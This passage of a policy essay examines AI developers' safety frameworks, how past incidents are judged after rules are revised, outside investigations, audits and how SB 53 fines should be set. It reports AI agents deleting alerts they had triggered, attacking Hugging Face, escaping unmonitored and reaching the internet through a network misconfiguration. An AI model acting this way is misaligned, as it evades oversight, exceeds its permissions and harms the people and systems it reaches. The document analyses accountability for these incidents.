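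The system card also contains some contrary evidence. US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. In one simulated attack, it found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts it had triggered, and completed the task. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored its ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do, which is the type of argument OpenAI made.

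Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived anyone, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested the same. The model may therefore have posed little danger inside the company. That would be a reason for a low penalty, but OpenAI could still have failed to do what its framework required.

The argument returned in July. Nolan reported that the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days and that the Midas Project's founder had asked where the safeguards were. Working independently for that long seems to meet even OpenAI's condition. OpenAI admitted that the model that escaped had not been monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's remaining defence would be that a test isn't an internal deployment.

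In February, the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. No official finding on the release appears to have followed. The suit that Attorney General Bonta filed in November concerns the Hugging Face attack.

### Changing the wording after the event

OpenAI published its clarification in the same document that announced the model. Under the clarified wording, there was no breach on February 5, but there is a strong case for one under the April 2025 wording. OpenAI has promised to make its intended meaning explicit in later versions. If people then judge old releases by the newest text, the dispute will drop out of the record even though no one has resolved it.

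The revision OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face incident could have a larger effect. Under the April 2025 text, once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On August 18, eleven days after concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. It had put many Astra workloads on hold but let others run under stricter security. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, apparently without having published a new version of the framework. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether the measures it described in August meet the "Critical standard", which the framework never defined. If the next version defines the standard as those measures, Astra's development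 will look compliant from the start.

The revision may well make the framework stricter, and OpenAI had good reason to change rules that were not written with events like July's in mind. The change is a problem only if OpenAI applies the new rules instead of the old ones to events that happened before the revision.

Two rules would prevent this. Each event should be judged by the text in force on the day it happened, even if it is discovered later, and a clarification should apply only from its publication. This would also benefit developers, since a new, stricter duty could not turn their past conduct into a breach. If the old wording supports two readings equally well, an outside reviewer should choose the stricter one, because the developer wrote the text and could have made it clearer.

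The second rule is to publish a changelog with every revision. It should give the old and new wording, the date, the reason and the person who approved the change. It should also list each past or pending case whose outcome would change. An entry for the clarification might read: "February 5, 2026: Misalignment safeguards now require long-range autonomy. This affects GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day. Its compliance under the previous wording is disputed."

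Current practice falls short of this. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a change log, but thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the log was incomplete and that readers shouldn't rely on it. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification, but doesn't require them to list the cases the change affects.

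A developer may also have two safety documents in force at once. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the policy, it would breach its own rules but probably not SB 53's requirement to follow its framework. A record of breaches therefore has to name the document as well as the version.

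Holding developers to their exact words could encourage them to promise less. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and a developer can hardly breach a promise to consider something. The two rules preserve the commitments developers have made, but an outside body would have to set minimum requirements for those commitments.

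### What outside checks have achieved

METR and Redwood Research had more inside access to a developer than any earlier investigators whose work on the 2026 incidents is public. They established roughly how many agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and what the agents were trying to do, neither of which OpenAI's first announcement revealed.

Mission Local describes limits on their access. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The first known message between agents dates from May 12, so the window covered less than a third of the 63 days from that message to July 13. It also ended six days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity in its own systems.

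The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problems. The period they examined included June 27, when a security tool raised an alert and staff let the run continue, but the agreement excluded judging that decision. The investigators could therefore count exceedances based on what the agents did. Whether OpenAI was in breach depends largely on what its staff knew and did, which the investigators had agreed not to assess.

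OpenAI did not have to allow an outside investigation, and a narrow scope probably helped the investigators publish within weeks. A company that expects lawsuits is also unlikely to invite outsiders to assign blame, so determining whether a breach occurred requires an investigator whose scope the company doesn't set. California's lawsuit may reveal more, since a court can order OpenAI to produce documents. Members of Congress have also demanded key records, with little success.

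Other outsiders check what developers promise. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas. They published all 780 scores, each with quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Area | Median score | Score if one company adopted the best practice found on every criterion |
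|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that companies could triple the median score by adopting one another's practices. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Both practices are already routine in banking.

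The grades depend on the study's criteria, which are demanding and come from an earlier proposal. Siméon Campos, the proposal's lead author, also worked on the study.

### Auditors and the standards they apply

An auditor with a right to see a developer's records could check what METR, Redwood and the graders could not. SB 53 doesn't require such an auditor, but the vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, about a year and a half after the Hugging Face attack, and California adopted its own laws on AI auditing in 2026.

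Gallagher argues that audits achieve little if the standard is weak. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Financial auditing avoids this problem because companies don't write the standards they apply. In the US, an independent board writes accounting standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

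AI developers have no shared standards body yet, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A shared standard would stop each company from adjusting its own rules to suit a release. But if the three companies control the body's budget and board, they will still be jointly writing the rules that apply to them.

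An auditor could best check a count of breaches by sampling the events the developer did not count. Suppose a developer closed 2,000 security alerts in a year as harmless, and an auditor rereads 100 of them at random and finds 3 real incidents. The best estimate is that the developer missed 60 incidents that year, with an exact 95% upper confidence bound of about 150. If the developer had reported only five incidents, it would need to explain the large discrepancy.

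### What a breach costs

The frameworks provide for pauses and extra safeguards but hardly any punishment. In its framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for a confirmed breach. Its most expensive measures followed incidents and crossings that it never described as breaches. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. Its expanded monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. These measures probably cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53 would have, but OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended.

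Under SB 53, the penalty for a violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

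The size of a penalty under California law depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which Stelling and colleagues call legally unclear. Suppose the invented developer releases three model versions before its safety group has approved the safeguards, and falsely states for each version that it followed its framework. The group approves the safeguards 60 days after the first release.

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
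|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million |
| Each version released | 3 | $3 million |
| Each release and each false statement | 6 | $6 million |
| Each day without approval | 60 | $60 million |

SB 53 lists failing to follow a framework and making a false statement as separate grounds for a penalty, which supports counting six violations. Counting days would be harder to defend, because the law sets the maximum per violation and doesn't make each day a new violation. The attorney general should publish what counts as one violation before the first case. Otherwise, developers will have a reason to merge events in their records, while the state will have a reason to split them. Counting one violation per rule broken and per model version would be workable, with the length of the breach affecting the size of the penalty.

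### Penalties that discourage detection

Fining a developer for every recorded breach makes it expensive for the developer to look for breaches. Suppose a developer commits ten breaches in a year, each carrying a $1 million fine. If it monitors its models, it finds all ten and must report them, but if it doesn't, outsiders discover only some of them. The table shows how the expected fines change when the fine for a self-reported breach is lower.

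| Share that outsiders discover | Fine for a self-reported breach | Total if the developer doesn't look | Total if it looks and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | $1 million | $10 million |
| 10% | Half | $1 million | $5 million |
| 10% | 5% of the full fine | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 40% | 30% of the full fine | $4 million | $3 million |

Reporting is cheaper only if the share of the fine that remains is smaller than the chance of discovery. If outsiders discover one breach in ten, the discount must exceed 90%, so 50% is far too small. A 95% discount would work, but it would halve the developer's total cost from breaches, from $1 million to $0.5 million, and weaken its reason to avoid them. In the last row, outsiders discover more breaches, so a smaller discount is enough, and the total cost of ten breaches is three times what it was without monitoring. Audits and whistleblower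 protections raise the chance of discovery, so self-reports can be treated leniently with less loss of deterrence. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

The table leaves out the cost of monitoring and the damage from publicity, which may matter more than the fines. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself, and California sued it four months later. Google kept its break-ins quiet for about four months, though it now faces questions about them too. A developer comparing the two cases could conclude that silence is safer until the incident becomes public. A discount on SB 53 fines would not change this if the state could still use the developer's report to bring a much larger claim under another law.

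The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is a tested model. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

AI developers could receive similar protection if they report a breach by the legal deadline, preserve the logs and fix the cause. The protection should not cover a manager who knowingly releases a model without approval, or a second escape through a gap that the developer had already found. A developer that reported an escape on time might pay $50,000 instead of $1 million, but the escape would still count as one breach.
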